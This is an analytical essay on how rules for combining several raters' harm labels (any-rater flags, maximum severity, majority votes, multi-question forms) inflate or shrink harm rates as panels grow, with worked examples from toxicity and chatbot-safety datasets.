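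The strictest judge on a panel of AI models can vary by topic. *aipsy-judge* (2026) compares three models that judged the psychological safety of the same chatbot turns. Claude flagged 30.8 percent of the relevant turns for poor handling of a crisis, and Gemini flagged 9.7 percent. GPT-5 was the strictest on failures to keep appropriate boundaries, flagging 28.6 percent against Gemini's 5.4 percent. An any-judge rule would flag at least as many turns as Claude did on crises and at least as many as GPT-5 did on boundaries, so the panel would be stricter overall than any of its members.

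### Careless clicking

Random clicks make the harm rate rise faster as raters are added, because they give even harmless items some chance of a flag and rarely land on the same item twice. Suppose 5 percent of all ratings are coin flips between "harmful" and "harmless". Each rater then has a 2.5 percent chance of flagging a prompt that no attentive rater would flag, and the any-rater rule labels 12 percent of such prompts harmful with five raters and 22 percent with ten.

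A rater who always answers "harmless" slows the rise, since a panel of five that includes one works like a panel of four. A rater who always answers "harmful" distorts the harm rate far more, because every item they rate is labelled harmful. If 1 percent of the pool does this and each item gets five new raters, these raters flag 4.9 percent of the items. If the same five raters label every item, there is a 4.9 percent chance that the whole dataset is labelled harmful.

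Some raters do give fixed answers. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of the 123 people who rated the 350 DICES conversations, for reasons that included finishing suspiciously fast and giving every conversation the same label. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) studied these raters and a second group of crowd workers in *Balancing Quality and Variation*. Most of the raters marked as careless gave answers that looked statistically like everyone else's. The minority who stood out tended to give less random answers than attentive raters did.

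*Brexit Means Brexit* (2026) reports that some prolific crowd workers labelled Reddit posts without reading them, even though the project required workers to have had at least 98 percent of their past work approved. The project then dropped workers who agreed with the majority of the other raters on fewer than a quarter of posts. Such a filter needs care under the any-rater rule, because the people who disagree with the majority include those who flag items alone. Removing them lowers the harmful-label rate whether their flags were careless or considered. Fleisig and colleagues found that common filters often removed people who disagreed instead of people who were careless, and they recommend removing fewer than 5 percent of raters based on their answers.

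### Raters who share guidelines or confer

Detailed guidelines usually slow the rise, because they push each post's probability of being flagged towards zero or one. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, Fleiss' kappa was 0.20 for annotators who gave their personal view and 0.78 for those with detailed guidelines. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and for yes/no votes it is close to the intraclass correlation. If both groups had flagged 10 percent of posts on average and the beta-binomial model fitted their votes, the any-rater rule with 20 raters per group would label 54 percent of posts harmful in the first group and 18 percent in the second.

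Guidelines can still raise the harm rate with one rater, which is where the rise starts. A rule against any mention of poisons would raise the cyanide question's propensity from 0.2 to nearly 1, so even a single rater would almost certainly label it harmful.

Discussion before a vote also tends to slow the rise. If a rater who would flag an item persuades three others to flag it too, the label stays the same because one flag is enough. The label changes if the others persuade a lone flagger not to flag the item, or if the discussion reveals a problem that nobody would have flagged alone. A group that always reaches agreement effectively casts one vote, regardless of its size.

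But discussing the standard in advance may not be enough to make raters agree. The three psychiatrists shared a written rubric and spent 90 minutes discussing the scales and practice ratings before rating separately. The intraclass correlation of their scores still ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight factors.

Language models can give correlated votes even when they don't confer. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models judged 1,000 items with known answers, and all nine were wrong on 51 of them. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. *SynthAVE* (2026) tested 21 judge configurations and found an average error correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them. When any rater's flag is enough, the harm rate should therefore rise more slowly as raters are added if they are all one model with different prompts than if they are unrelated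 models.

Both papers convert the correlation into an effective number of votes, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), which comes to 2.2 for the nine judges and 2.6 for the 21. This number describes how precise an average of the votes is, and using it in the any-rater formula gives a rate that is too low. If nine judges flag 10 percent of items on average and their votes have a correlation of 0.39, the beta-binomial model gives a harmful-label rate of 30 percent, while 1 − 0.9^2.2 gives 21 percent. Independent votes would give 61 percent. The effective number never exceeds 1/ρ, about 2.6 in this example, but the any-rater rate keeps rising with each added judge who might flag an item the others did not.

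## What happens with severity scales and long lists of harm types?

On many rating forms, raters score how severe the harm is or answer a separate question about each of a dozen or more kinds of harm, rather than giving a single yes or no. The any-rater calculation applies to both. A severity scale has a separate harm rate at each level, and each question on a list gives every rater another chance to flag the item.

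### The highest of several ratings

Under the maximum-severity rule, an item's label stays below a given level only if every rater stays below it. Let F be the probability that one rater chooses something milder than level s. If n raters judge independently, all of them do so with probability F^n, which gives

probability that the label is s or worse = 1 − F^n

When an item's label is the most severe rating it receives, the any-rater formula applies with F, the probability that a rater chooses a level below the one in question, in place of 1 − p. Suppose a random rater calls an item harmless with probability 80 percent, mild with 12 percent, moderate with 6 percent and severe with 2 percent. F is then 0.80 for mild, 0.92 for moderate and 0.98 for severe. With five raters, the label is moderate or worse with probability 1 − 0.92^5, or 34 percent.

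| Panel size | Mild or worse | Moderate or worse | Severe | Average label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 8% | 2% | 0.30 |
| 3 | 49% | 22% | 5.9% | 0.77 |
| 5 | 67% | 34% | 9.6% | 1.11 |
| 10 | 89% | 57% | 18% | 1.64 |
| 50 | 100% | 98% | 64% | 2.62 |

The last column gives the average label, scored from 0 for harmless to 3 for severe. It equals the sum of the three probabilities before it, because a severe label counts in all three columns, a moderate label in two and a mild label in one. If three raters judged each response from one chatbot and five judged each response from another, the chatbots would get average labels of 0.77 and 1.11 even if they behaved identically. The mean of the raters' own scores would stay at about 0.30 for any panel size.

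As more raters label each item, the share of items at the middle severity levels rises and then falls. The share labelled exactly "mild" grows from 12 percent with one rater to 35 percent with seven, then shrinks to 1.5 percent with fifty, because by then at least one rater has nearly always chosen "moderate" or "severe". A project that tracked only its mild labels could wrongly conclude that its data had become safer.

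### Why the most severe level grows by the largest factor

Going from one rater to five multiplies the severe rate by 4.8, the rate of moderate or worse by 4.3 and the rate of mild or worse by 3.4. The severe rate grows most in proportion because, as with rarely flagged items under the any-rater rule, two raters seldom choose severe for the same item, so few of the added votes go to items that already have the label. The rate of mild or worse has less room to grow, since it starts at 20 percent and can only grow fivefold before it reaches 100 percent, while the severe rate starts at 2 percent and could grow fiftyfold. In percentage points, however, the rate of mild or worse rises more, by 47 compared with 7.6 for the severe rate.

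With five raters, 9.2 percent of items get exactly one "severe" vote and 0.4 percent get two or more, so 96 percent of the severe labels also depend on a single rater. The label does not show how many raters chose it.

These figures assume that every item has the same chance of each rating. The results change if everyone calls three quarters of the items harmless and all the mild, moderate and severe ratings fall on the remaining quarter. With the same overall shares of ratings, five raters would then label only 25 percent of items mild or worse, down from 67 percent. The severe rate would barely change, falling from 9.6 to 8.5 percent, because only 8 percent of ratings within that quarter are "severe" and they rarely fall on the same item. If raters agreed completely on which 2 percent of items were severe, the rate would stay at 2 percent for any panel size. The severe rate therefore grows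 faster with panel size when severe ratings come from lone raters than when raters agree on the same items.

In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) used the median of five toxicity ratings because a single outlier often determined the maximum. In the example above, the median of five ratings is mild or worse for 5.8 percent of items and severe for fewer than one in 10,000. The median discards nearly all the lone severe votes, including any from a rater who noticed something the others missed.

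*Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval* (2026) uses human review for such cases. Three language models rated the risk of 6,108 software tools that an AI agent might use, on a scale from 1 to 5. The project took the median when the ratings differed by at most one level, and a human reviewed the tool when they differed by more. Only six tools received the highest final rating. In the four-level example with three raters, this procedure would send 22 percent of items to a reviewer, including nearly all the items that the maximum-severity rule would label moderate or worse.

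A project can also use different rules for different severity levels. In *ProsocialDialog* (2022), a dataset of conversations about problematic behaviour, one vote out of three is enough for the most severe label, while the milder labels depend on the number of votes.

The direction of the scale also determines whether adding raters raises or lowers the average score under the maximum-severity rule. Reviewers in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) scored responses from 0 for unsafe to 3 for safe, and the paper reports average scores. On that scale, the rule would use the lowest score each response received, and the average of those scores would fall as raters were added.

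### How does a long list of questions add flags?

Some projects, including DICES, count a rater as flagging an item if that rater answers yes to any question on a list. If a form has m questions, each with probability q of a yes, and the answers are independent, a rater says no to all of them with probability (1 − q)^m. The any-rater rule then gives

probability of a harmful label = 1 − (1 − q)^(m × n)

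In this formula, adding questions has the same effect as adding raters. Five raters who each answer 16 questions give an item 80 chances of a yes, the same as 80 raters who each answer one question. The next table uses a yes rate of 1 percent per question.

| Questions on the form | 1 rater | 3 raters | 5 raters | 10 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 3% | 5% | 10% |
| 5 | 5% | 14% | 22% | 39% |
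| 16 | 15% | 38% | 55% | 80% |
| 24 | 21% | 51% | 70% | 91% |

With 16 questions, a single rater flags 15 percent of items, and five raters together flag 55 percent. Lengthening the form to 24 questions raises the rate for five raters to 70 percent, with the same items and raters. In DICES, raters answered 16 questions in one part and 24 in the other.

A project can ask one question about harm of any type instead of going through a list. *SimBench* (2025), a test of how well language models predict human answers, asks whether the chatbot's last response in a DICES conversation is unsafe overall for any reason. Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024), in *Annotation alignment*, likewise asked models for one overall score from 1 to 5, although the human raters used for comparison had judged several criteria separately. A careless rater has 16 chances to click "yes" by mistake on a list of 16 questions,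 compared with one chance on a single question. But a list can also remind a careful rater to check for misinformation or stereotypes, so not all the extra flags are errors.

### Why correlated answers lower the rate

A rater who sees a racist joke may answer yes to questions about hate, stereotypes and policy violations, but this still counts as one flag. The effect of such overlap follows from a simple identity:

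share of ratings that are flags = average yes answers per rating ÷ average yes answers per flag

A rating here means all of one rater's answers about one item, and a flag is a rating with at least one yes. With 16 questions and a 1 percent yes rate, the average rating contains 0.16 yes answers. If the answers are independent, the average flag contains 1.08 yes answers, so 15 percent of ratings are flags, as in the table. If the average flag contains four yes answers, only 4 percent of ratings are flags, and five independent raters label 18 percent of items harmful rather than 55 percent.

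The rate falls further when raters agree about which items to flag, as it does on a yes/no form. The average yes rate on each question is the same in all these cases, so a project can't work out its harmful-label rate from those averages alone.

Yes answers to different categories are likely to be positively correlated, because some items are worse than others in several ways. In the toxicity survey, Kumar and colleagues found that insults, profanity, identity attacks, threats and sexual harassment were all more common in comments rated extremely toxic than in those rated slightly toxic. The correlation can be negative if a form allows only one category per item. Each rating then contains at most one yes answer, so an average of 0.16 yes answers per rating means that 16 percent of ratings contain a flag, slightly more than if the answers were independent.

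### Does the order of combining matter?

Under the any-rater rule, the order makes no difference, because an item is harmful if any rater says yes to any question. Under majority voting, the order can reverse the label. Suppose a chatbot recommends a herbal tea for a child's fever, and three raters each answer two questions about the reply.

| | Is the advice dangerous? | Is the advice false? | Yes to either question |
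|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Rater 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Rater 3 | No | No | No |
| Majority | No | No | Yes |

When most raters flag a reply but no single question gets a majority of yes answers, the label depends on the order of the steps. A project labels the reply harmless if it takes the majority on each question and then checks whether any majority is a yes. It labels the reply harmful if it first checks whether each rater said yes to anything and then takes the majority of raters. The reverse disagreement can't happen, because if most raters say yes to one question, most raters have flagged the reply, and the second method labels it harmful too. The second method therefore produces at least as many harmful labels as the first.

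On long forms, the order in which answers are combined can make a very large difference. Suppose five raters each answer 16 questions, with independent yes answers at a rate of 1 percent. Counting each rater who says yes to any question as a flagger, then taking a majority vote across raters, labels 2.6 percent of items harmful. Taking a majority vote on each question first, then counting the item as harmful if any question gets a majority, labels about one in 6,300. At a yes rate of 5 percent, the figures are 61 percent and 1.8 percent. Each rater then has a 56 percent chance of saying yes to at least one question, so adding raters makes a majority of flaggers more likely. With 16 questions, this happens whenever the yes rate is above 4.2 percent.

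Legal theorists call this problem the doctrinal paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* illustrates it with three judges who must decide whether a defendant broke a contract. The defendant is liable only if the contract forbade an action and the defendant took it. Two judges accept each condition, but only one accepts both, so a majority vote on liability contradicts the majority votes on the conditions. The fever reply has the same structure. It is harmless only if the advice is neither dangerous nor false. Most raters say the advice isn't dangerous and most say it isn't false, but only one rater says both.

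In *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*, List (2002) calculated how often the two methods disagree if voters judge independently. In one of the paper's scenarios, adapted here to a harm form with two questions, 49 percent of raters say no to both questions, 20 percent say yes only to the first, 20 percent say yes only to the second and 11 percent say yes to both. The methods give different labels 12 percent of the time with three raters, 36 percent with eleven and 58 percent with 101. The probability of disagreement approaches 100 percent as the panel grows, because 51 percent of raters flag the item but only 31 percent say yes to any one question. If 51 percent instead say no to both and 9 percent say yes to both, that probability eventually falls towards zero.

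If the questions have correct answers, starting with questions can correct individual mistakes that remain when starting with raters. Suppose an item is harmless and each rater has a 65 percent chance of answering each of two questions correctly. The majority of a large panel will almost certainly be right on both questions. But only 42 percent of raters will get both right, so most will flag the item. List shows that the two methods almost always disagree in large panels if raters' accuracy on each question is between 50 and about 71 percent. By the same calculation, most raters will clear a harmless item on a 16-question form only if they are right more than 95.8 percent of the time on each question.

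Starting with questions also gives a reason for the label, since a majority has agreed on a specific harm. But votes can split when raters object to the same words under different categories, such as when one calls a remark an insult and another calls it an identity attack. Among comments that all five raters in the toxicity survey considered toxic, only 0.4 percent received identical sets of categories from all five. Merging often-confused categories before counting the votes would reduce this problem.

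Overall severity scores also depend on whether the highest score is taken before or after averaging. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* scores medical answers from 0 to 5 in six categories, averages three AI judges' scores in each category, and takes the highest average as the overall risk. If each judge gives a 3 in a different category and 0 everywhere else, three categories average 1, so the overall risk is 1. Averaging each judge's highest score would instead give 3. Such splits are most likely when judges disagree about which category applies. In that study, agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect was between 0.53 and 0.71 for four of the categories, but only 0.19 and 0.31 for the two that depended most on clinical judgement.

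## What do datasets with several raters per item show?

Checking the arithmetic against real votes requires knowing how many raters flagged each item, but many projects publish only a single label per item. Five collections of tweets, comments and chatbot conversations give enough detail to calculate the any-rater harm rate or set limits on it. In the two with the fullest counts, a set of Brazilian tweets and an archive of news comments, that rate is well above the rate under majority vote but below what it would be if every item were equally likely to be flagged.

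Most of these datasets were built by deliberately seeking out doubtful content, so the percentages would be lower for ordinary traffic, which is mostly harmless.

### From one rater to three

Leite and colleagues had 42 volunteers at a Brazilian university label 1,500 tweets each, with three people reading each of the 21,000 tweets. Volunteers could choose one or more of six categories of offence, or none. The researchers deliberately chose tweets likely to be abusive. Sixty percent came from a search for words and hashtags that often appear in abusive posts, and the rest mentioned about fifty famous users who attract abuse.

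With all six categories combined, 44 percent of the tweets count as toxic if one rater is enough, 21 percent if two are required and 7 percent if all three are. The last two figures are hard to interpret. The row for two raters adds up to 20,990 tweets instead of 21,000. The paper also says its strictest rule requires all three raters to choose the same category, but the table counts 1,490 tweets under that rule, and at most 1,253 meet it.

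The counts for single categories don't have this problem. At least one rater called 6,652 tweets obscene, at least two raters called 2,403 obscene, and all three agreed on 612. These counts include each tweet once for every vote it received, so their sum, 9,667, is the total number of "obscene" votes. Dividing by the 63,000 ratings gives an individual flag rate of 15.3 percent.

The any-rater rule labels 31.7 percent of the tweets obscene, about twice the rate at which individual raters flag them, and majority rule labels 11.4 percent obscene. If every tweet were equally likely to be flagged, the any-rater rate would be 39.3 percent. The actual rate is lower because raters' flags tend to fall on the same tweets.

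The counts also give the rate for two raters. If a project had used two of the three votes on each tweet, picked at random, a tweet with one "obscene" vote would have counted as obscene two times out of three, and a tweet with two or three would always have counted. The expected rate is 24.9 percent, so the second rater adds 9.6 percentage points and the third adds 6.8. If every tweet had the same chance of getting an "obscene" vote, they would have added 13.0 and 11.0.

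The same calculation works for the other categories:

| Category | One rater | Any of three raters | Growth | Any-rater labels that rest on one vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LGBTQ+phobia | 0.94% | 1.64% | 1.7 times | 49% |
| Insult | 10.7% | 20.9% | 1.9 times | 57% |
| Obscene | 15.3% | 31.7% | 2.1 times | 64% |
| Xenophobia | 0.33% | 0.72% | 2.2 times | 72% |
| Misogyny | 0.99% | 2.20% | 2.2 times | 71% |
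| Racism | 0.28% | 0.66% | 2.3 times | 76% |

With three raters, the rate can at most triple. The rate for LGBTQ+phobia grew least, even though rare categories have the most room to grow, because the volunteers agreed on it more than on any other category. Leite and colleagues suggest that these tweets have a more distinctive vocabulary. The volunteers agreed least on racism. Three quarters of the tweets that the any-rater rule labels racist have only one vote, though that category has only 138 tweets.

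A form with more categories also draws more flags. The any-rater rate is 31.7 percent for obscenity alone and 44.1 percent for all six categories together. The combined rate is much lower than the sum of the six separate rates, 57.8 percent, because many tweets drew votes in more than one category.

### How well can three votes predict ten?

The beta-binomial model from earlier can extend the obscenity figures to larger panels. Matching the individual flag rate and the share of rater pairs who both voted "obscene" gives a ≈ 0.43 and b ≈ 2.38. With these values, the model predicts that all three raters would vote "obscene" on about 610 tweets, and the actual number was 612. It projects that at least one rater would flag about 41 percent of tweets with five raters and about 53 percent with ten, though nobody collected the extra votes to check this.

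Models that agree on small panels can predict different rates for large ones, so one good match doesn't show that the model is right. Three votes per tweet determine the averages of p, p² and p³ across the tweets, but the rate for five raters also depends on the averages of p⁴ and p⁵.

Two different mixes of tweets would each reproduce the published counts (the percentages here are rounded). In the first, 19 percent of the tweets have a 53 percent chance of getting an "obscene" vote from a random rater, and the rest have a 6 percent chance. In the second, 52 percent never get such a vote, 46 percent have a 30 percent chance, and just under 2 percent always get one. If raters judge independently, every mix that matches the counts gives a share of tweets flagged by at least one rater that lies between the shares for these two mixes.

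| Panel size | Lowest possible | Beta-binomial projection | Highest possible | Identical tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32% | 32% | 32% | 39% |
| 5 | 40% | 41% | 41% | 57% |
| 10 | 46% | 53% | 58% | 81% |
| 50 | 48% | 75% | 97% | 100% |

The projection is therefore tight for five raters, rough for ten, and close to a guess for fifty. The limits assume that new raters come from the same pool and read the tweets the same way. They also leave out sampling error, which is small with 21,000 tweets.

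Estimating the any-rater rate from a published agreement score instead of the votes can give a wrong answer even for three raters. The obscenity counts imply an intraclass correlation of 0.26, but Leite and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49 for the same category. The two measures should nearly coincide for yes/no votes, and it is unclear why they differ here. With 0.49, the beta-binomial model gives an any-rater rate of 26 percent for three raters, well below the actual 31.7 percent.

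### Drawing small panels from a large one

When a dataset has many votes per item, the harm rate for smaller panels can be estimated without a model by drawing small panels from those votes. Aroyo and colleagues point out that the DICES dataset allows this, because in one part of it the same 104 raters voted on all 350 conversations.

Suppose k of an item's N raters flagged it, and a project draws n of the N at random. The panel produces no flag only if all its members come from the N − k raters who did not flag the item. There are C(N − k, n) such panels out of C(N, n) possible ones, where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n people from N. So

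probability of a harmful label = 1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)

If 10 of the 104 raters flagged a conversation, a panel of three includes at least one of them with probability

1 − (94 × 93 × 92) / (104 × 103 × 102) = 26 percent

A panel of five does so with probability 40 percent.

| Raters who flagged it, out of 104 | 3 raters | 5 raters | 10 raters | All 104 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9% | 4.8% | 9.6% | 100% |
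| 3 | 8.5% | 13.9% | 26.4% | 100% |
| 10 | 26.4% | 40.3% | 65.4% | 100% |
| 34 | 69.9% | 86.8% | 98.5% | 100% |

With p = 10/104, the formula for independent raters gives 39.7 percent for five raters, slightly less than the exact 40.3 percent. The formula is lower because it allows the same rater to be drawn twice, and the second draw adds no new judgement. The difference is small here but grows as the panel approaches the size of the pool.

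Averaging the exact formula over all 350 conversations, using each conversation's own k, would give the expected harmful-label rate for any panel size up to 104 and account for differences between conversations. To see how much the rate depends on who is on a fixed panel, a researcher could draw five raters, apply their votes to all 350 conversations, and repeat this for many of the roughly 92 million possible five-rater panels.

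Aroyo and colleagues do not report an any-rater rate, but its possible range can be estimated from their individual ratings. Of the 36,400 ratings, 33 percent were "unsafe", 6 percent were "unsure" and the rest were "safe". If only "unsafe" counts as a flag, the any-rater rate is between 33 and about 70 percent for three raters, and between 33 and about 87 percent for five. The lower limit assumes that raters always agree, and the upper limit assumes that every conversation has the same chance of being flagged by any given rater.

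Even the lower limit is high, because people were trying to provoke the chatbot. Experts judged about 60 percent of the conversations as not benign, so ordinary conversations would give lower rates.

Each conversation also has an expert's label, so the dataset could help determine whether the extra labels are mistakes. Averaging the formula over the conversations that the experts called unsafe would give the rate at which a small panel catches them, and averaging it over the others would give the panel's false alarm rate by the experts' standard.

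### What does full agreement reveal?

Some projects publish only how often all raters agreed. The share of items on which raters disagreed is still a minimum for the any-rater rate, because at least one rater chose something other than "harmless" for each of those items.

In *The Problem of Majority Voting in Crowdsourcing with Binary Classes*, Salminen, Kamel and colleagues (2021) studied 3,000 crowd labels for a dataset of online hate. Panels of three raters agreed unanimously on 28.4 percent of the items, and panels of nine on 19.5 percent. The any-rater rule would therefore label at least 71.6 percent of the items hateful with three raters and at least 80.5 percent with nine. The rates are higher if some of the unanimous panels agreed that an item was hateful. These minimums hold even if the raters had more than two possible answers, as long as only one meant "harmless".

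With three raters and two possible answers, majority rule always produces a label, even when the vote splits. Salminen and colleagues argue that this can give researchers false confidence, and in this dataset the vote split on more than 70 percent of the items. An online hate dataset probably contains many more contested items than a sample of ordinary comments would, so we can't infer much about a typical website from either minimum.

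The change from three to nine raters is harder to interpret than either minimum alone. If nine people give yes/no votes and split five to four, three of them picked at random agree one time in six, and any other split makes agreement more likely. So if all nine agree on 19.5 percent of items, random trios from the same panels should agree on at least 19.5 + 80.5/6 = 32.9 percent. The published figure for three raters is 28.4 percent. That figure may come from different items, or from particular raters instead of random ones. In either case, the nine-point rise in the minimum isn't purely an effect of panel size.

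The results for ten raters raise the same doubt. Salminen and colleagues found more agreement with ten raters than with any other number, but adding a tenth rater to a panel of nine can break unanimity but cannot create it. If their finding refers to full agreement, the ten-rater panels must have judged different items or had different members.

### How far apart are the any-rater and majority rates?

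In the toxicity survey by Kumar and colleagues, five people rated each of 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan on a five-level scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". The median rating was "not at all toxic" for 53 percent of the comments, but all five raters chose that level for only 28 percent of those, or about 15 percent of the whole set. If a rating of "slightly toxic" or worse counts as a flag, about 85 percent of the comments would be labelled toxic under the any-rater rule, compared with 47 percent by the median.

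All five raters gave the same rating, at any level, to 15 percent of the comments, a separate figure that supports this estimate. Nearly all of these unanimous ratings were therefore "not at all toxic".

A stricter threshold for a flag than "slightly toxic" would give a lower rate, but taking each comment's highest rating also increases the share rated "extremely toxic". Kumar and colleagues report that these highest ratings are spread fairly evenly over the five levels. If the 85 percent were spread exactly evenly over the four toxic levels, about 21 percent of all comments would be "extremely toxic", compared with 1 percent by the median rating.

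They objected to the maximum because it often reflected a single outlier, but the published percentages don't show how often this happened at the lowest threshold. The 38 percent of comments that counted as toxic under the any-rater rule but not under the median each had one or two raters out of five who saw some toxicity, and two raters are harder to dismiss as outliers than one. Some of the differences between raters were also systematic. With other traits held constant, LGBTQ+ participants had 1.64 times the odds of rating a comment at least moderately toxic, and people who had themselves been targets of toxic content had 1.48 times the odds.

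Kumar and colleagues chose five raters per comment after a pilot in which ten people rated each of 200 comments. They counted how many ratings a comment needed before the share of raters who found it at least moderately toxic came within 10 percent of the share among all ten. Two ratings were enough for 37 percent of the comments, and five were enough for 78 percent. Five raters can therefore be enough to estimate the share of people who object to a comment, but its highest rating may still rise with a sixth or tenth rater.

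The news comments in the Jigsaw dataset come from Civil Comments, a platform that hosted discussions for news sites until 2017. *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (Duchêne, Jamet and colleagues, 2023) reports that 8 percent of the two million comments are toxic when the cutoff is half of the raters rather than any single rater. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue, 2026) analyses 1.25 million of the comments, all from reply threads. One random rater per comment would call 10.0 percent of these toxic or very toxic, and at least half of the raters did so for 7.6 percent.

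Yue also reports how the rate changes with the share of raters required. The last row of this table is an estimate from other figures in the same paper:

| Raters who must call the comment toxic | Comments labelled toxic |
|---|---|
| At least 80% | 1.6% |
| At least 70% | 3.0% |
| At least 60% | 5.0% |
| At least 50% | 7.6% |
| At least 40% | 10.8% |
| At least 30% | 14.3% |
| At least one rater | Between about 18% and 31% |

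At most, about 31 percent of all comments had a toxic vote from at least one rater. This figure includes the 7.6 percent of comments that half or more of the raters called toxic. It also includes about 25 percent of the remaining comments, which had at least one vote for toxicity or for a specific type of it, such as an insult or a threat. Some of these may have only a vote for a specific type, so the share with a toxic vote could be lower.

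The lower limit comes from the individual flag rate. On average, 10.0 percent of a comment's raters called it toxic. Comments that reached the 30 percent threshold can account for at most 8.7 points of that average. The remaining 1.3 points must come from comments with some toxic votes but a share below 30 percent, which must make up at least 4 percent of all comments. Adding these to the 14.3 percent that reached the threshold gives about 18 percent.

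The any-rater rule would therefore label two to four times as many comments toxic as the half-of-raters rule. If each of four raters independently had a 10 percent chance of flagging any comment, the any-rater rule would label 34 percent of comments toxic. The actual rate is again lower than this simplest formula predicts.

The sources disagree about how many raters saw each comment. Duchêne and colleagues write that ten annotators did, but the median in Yue's data is four, and 66 percent of the comments have exactly four. Yue infers that the project usually started with four raters and added more when those four disagreed. Such a design limits the effect of extra raters on an any-rater label, because if the first four disagree, at least one has already flagged the comment and further votes can't change the label.

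A threshold set as a share of raters also requires a different number of flags depending on the size of the panel. A 30 percent threshold requires one flag from three raters but two from four. Arhin and colleagues compare a comment flagged by one of three raters with another flagged by 100 of 1,000. The first scores 0.33 and the second 0.10, yet the first may not be more toxic, because its score comes from a single flag. The any-rater rule removes this difference by labelling both comments toxic, but it also treats one flag the same as 100.

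Yue's data also include a small test of using one language model as two raters. Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled the same 60,668 comments in two separate batches and flagged 22.3 percent each time. Its answer changed on only 2.4 percent of the comments, so about 23.5 percent got a flag in at least one batch. If two raters with the same flag rate had judged the comments independently, about 40 percent would have got at least one flag. The second run added only about 1.2 percentage points to the harm rate, but any panel that included Haiku would label at least 22 percent of the comments harmful, more than twice the flag rate of a single crowd rater.

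### How does the choice of items affect the gap?

Kumar and colleagues selected comments partly because people disagreed about them. They scored comments with Perspective, a Google tool that estimates how likely readers are to find a text toxic. In a pilot with 800 comments, raters agreed least about those with scores between 0.5 and 0.6 or between 0.7 and 0.8. The researchers then drew half of the final dataset from comments with scores between 0.5 and 0.8, and only 15 percent from comments with scores below 0.3, which raters mostly agreed were harmless. This gave them more disagreements to study, but it also raised the share of comments with at least one toxic rating.

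Suppose that only 5 percent of a website's comments resemble this sample and the rest are harmless comments, each of which 1 percent of raters would flag. With five raters, the any-rater rule labels 85 percent of the first group and 4.9 percent of the second, or 8.9 percent of all comments. The median rule labels about 2.4 percent. The any-rater rate is far below the survey's 85 percent, but it is 3.8 times the median rate, compared with 1.8 times in the survey. Just over half of the any-rater labels are on harmless comments.

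A sample with many doubtful items can therefore overstate how many items the any-rater rule would label harmful in ordinary use, and understate the ratio of that number to the number a majority rule would label. Civil Comments is the closest of the five collections to ordinary traffic, because it archives whole comment sections instead of posts picked for likely abuse. Its harm rates are lower than those in the toxicity survey, and its any-rater rate is at least 2.4 times its half-of-raters rate. Sampling explains only part of the difference between the two collections, because they also used different scales and thresholds.

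## Who uses these rules, and do their reasons hold?

Some dataset builders label content harmful if any rater flags it. They mostly argue that missing a severe harm is worse than raising a false alarm, or that majority voting silences minorities. Other projects deal with equally severe harms but use a majority vote or require every rater to agree.

### Datasets in which one vote is enough

In *ProsocialDialog*, the language model GPT-3 generates the lines of a speaker who brings up problematic topics, and three crowd workers judge whether those lines are "casual", "needs caution" or "needs intervention". A single vote for "needs intervention", the most severe option, is enough to assign that label because such cases "cannot be missed". Otherwise, one caution vote gives "possibly needs caution", two give "probably needs caution" and three give "needs caution", while "casual" requires all three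 workers to vote for it.

This grading limits the effect of a lone caution vote, which moves an item only one step up from "casual". An item is labelled "needs intervention" whether one rater or three voted for that label, but the researchers published the individual votes, so users can tell the cases apart.

Leite and colleagues call a Brazilian tweet toxic if at least one of its three volunteer raters marks any kind of offence. They argue that a post deserves the label if it makes any person uncomfortable, even if only a specific group would object. They warn that the rule is risky for systems that act against tweets automatically, but think it suits a model that alerts moderators, who then assess the tweet themselves.

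Three volunteers can't reliably apply an "any person" standard. If 2 percent of people in a country the size of Brazil would object to a tweet, that is millions of people, yet three randomly chosen raters would all pass it 94 percent of the time.

Ziegenbein and colleagues gave two reasons for calling an argument inappropriate if any of their three raters did. One was that these labels best matched those of a statistical method that weighs raters by reliability. The other was that the rule fits what they see as a widespread aim, to "accommodate minorities in language". Under this rule, 54 percent of the arguments count as inappropriate, and nobody objected to the other 46 percent. All three raters agreed on 60 percent of the arguments. If that figure refers to yes/no answers, all three objected to only about 14 percent, and about three quarters of the "inappropriate" labels would rest on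 one or two votes.

The minority argument applies to only part of this corpus. The raters also looked for confusing reasoning, which at least one found in 174 arguments, and serious spelling or grammar mistakes, which at least one found in 77. Counting a lone objection to spelling doesn't protect a minority, and it may disadvantage people who write in a second language. Ziegenbein and colleagues defined what is inappropriate, rather than what is appropriate, to preserve as much freedom of speech as possible, but a one-vote rule works against that aim by letting the strictest of three raters set the limit.

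### Either of two detectors

Automatic detectors can also vote. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *WildChat*, collected about a million conversations between the public and two chatbots built on OpenAI's models. They ran two toxicity detectors, Detoxify and OpenAI's moderation service, over every turn:

| Share of turns flagged | Detoxify | OpenAI | Either | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User turns | 8.12% | 6.05% | 10.46% | 3.73% |
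| Chatbot turns | 3.91% | 5.18% | 6.58% | 2.50% |

The paper's headline finding, that over 10 percent of interactions are toxic, is based on user turns flagged by either detector. Requiring both detectors to agree would reduce the figure to under 4 percent.

Zhao and colleagues checked examples that only one detector had flagged and found that most were toxic. This is good evidence for the rule, because the extra labels were more often right than wrong. But "most" could mean 55 percent or 95 percent. Turns with a single flag make up 6.7 percent of all user turns, so if only 55 percent of them were toxic, the rule would falsely flag about 3 percent of all user turns.

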